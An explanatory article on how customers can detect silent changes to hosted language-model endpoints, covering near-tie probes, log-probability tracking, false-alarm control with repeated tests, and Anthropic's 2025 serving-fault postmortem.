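To find near-ties, the program sends many very short random inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that give more than one answer. It records 50 replies to each of five such inputs as a baseline, then collects three replies per input in every later check. After a small change to the model, one of the two answers usually disappears.

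But rounding errors and other serving noise also shift the logits, and Chauvin and colleagues think this is part of why these inputs give several answers at temperature 0. If a server returns several answers when it is busy and only one when it is quiet, a daytime baseline will make the model appear to change every night.

Three replies per input are also too few for a rule that raises an alarm whenever a known answer is missing. If an input gives each of two answers half the time, all three replies match in 25% of checks. With five such inputs, the alarm would go off in 76% of checks even if nothing had changed. With eight replies per input, the rate would be about 4%. Chauvin and colleagues instead measured how far the distribution of answers had moved, averaged over the inputs. In live monitoring, they counted a change only if this distance stayed below a threshold for at least four days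 and then above it for at least another four.

Monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed eight changes. Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model, and its public changelog confirmed this change.

The methods differ greatly in cost, here at the prices of GPT-4.1:

| Method | What it needs from the service | Replies per hour | Cost per year | Detection score |
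|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text sampled at temperature 1 | 25 | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 1 | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Near-ties | Text at temperature 0, and inputs with near-ties | 15 | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The score is the probability that a changed model looks more different from the original than an unchanged one does, so guessing would score 0.5. The figure for near-ties comes from a separate experiment with more models, so small differences mean little. Chauvin and colleagues also designed the benchmark around very small changes, which Gao and colleagues did not build their test to find.

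### Thirty tests a month

Suppose a customer runs one test a day at the 5% level and nothing ever changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79.$$

Hourly tests would give about 36 false alarms in the same period. Tests that share a baseline are not independent, so an unusual baseline can produce a long run of false alarms that looks like a lasting change. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applied a test at the 5% level after every new observation to streams of scores in which nothing had changed, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams.

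The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which for 30 tests sets a threshold of 0.0017. It keeps the monthly risk of a false alarm below 5% but delays detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the choice of threshold as a tradeoff between false alarms and delay. If a test at the 5% level detects a lasting change in 80% of batches, the stricter threshold lowers that rate to about 37% and raises the average wait from 1.25 batches to 2.7.

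Another remedy is to confirm each alarm on a fresh batch. Two independent tests at the 5% level both give a false alarm 0.25% of the time, which makes the monthly false-alarm risk about 7%. Testing the second batch at the 1% level lowers it to 1.5%. The new batch should come from a different time window, and the customer should compare it with baseline runs that the first test did not use. Confirmation will miss a fault that lasts only an hour.

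Sequential tests let a customer check the results as often as they like. The program starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each batch by a number that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the chance of that *ever* happening is at most one in 20. One valid multiplier is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, where $p$ is the batch's *p*-value. A *p*-value of 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, so two in a row take it from 1 to 25 and raise an alarm. A *p*-value above 0.25 lowers the score.

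This guarantee fails if one unusual baseline lowers all the *p*-values together, so the baseline has to be large. With this multiplier, the score also shrinks during long quiet periods. After 30 days without a change, it is typically about 0.003, so a real change takes much longer to push it to 20. Restarting the score every month avoids this but adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm each time.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

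Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how hard real faults can be to detect, even for the provider. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Meanwhile, a misconfiguration occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug sometimes excluded the most probable token.

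Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". It has since developed more sensitive ones and plans to run evaluations continuously on production systems.

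The first fault would have barely moved an average score while it misrouted few requests. Suppose a model normally passes 90% of its tests and every misrouted request fails, which is surely too pessimistic. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score falls to 89.3%, and detecting that drop takes about 28,000 independent runs before the change and as many after it. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls to 75.6%, and about 100 runs before and 100 after are enough.

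Routing also made the fault uneven, because once a request reached a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same one. If a monitor sends all its repeats in one conversation, such a fault could therefore appear in none of the replies or in nearly all of them. Separate sessions spread over many time windows give a better estimate of how often it occurs. The compiler bug depended on batch size and on which operations had run before, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

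### What to do after an alarm

An alarm does not show that the change matters. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a programming test. One of the changes that log-probability tracking found was probably just a superficial difference in how the service converted tokens to text. A sensitive probe is best used to trigger a second test, which repeats the customer's own cases enough times to estimate the drift in refusals, errors or whatever else matters to them. The second test also needs a stored baseline.

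Finding the cause of a change takes other evidence. The customer should first check the logged hashes, in case their own software changed the request, and then check the provider's changelog or ask the provider. When Stability Monitor flagged the provider Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. Tools that identify which model is behind an endpoint may not help, because *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that a method that can tell two models apart may not detect a new serving configuration of the same model.

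If a hosted model grades the answers, a shift in scores may come from a change in that judge. Li has the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. A change in the product cannot affect those answers, so a shift in their grades suggests that the judge changed. When a silent upgrade replaced one judge with another, the method attributed the drift to the judge in all 60 runs. With a stricter grading prompt, which also lowered the product's scores, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. But if the product and the judge change at about the same time, the method reports only the judge's change. The team then has to grade old and new answers with one fixed judge to find out whether the product changed too.
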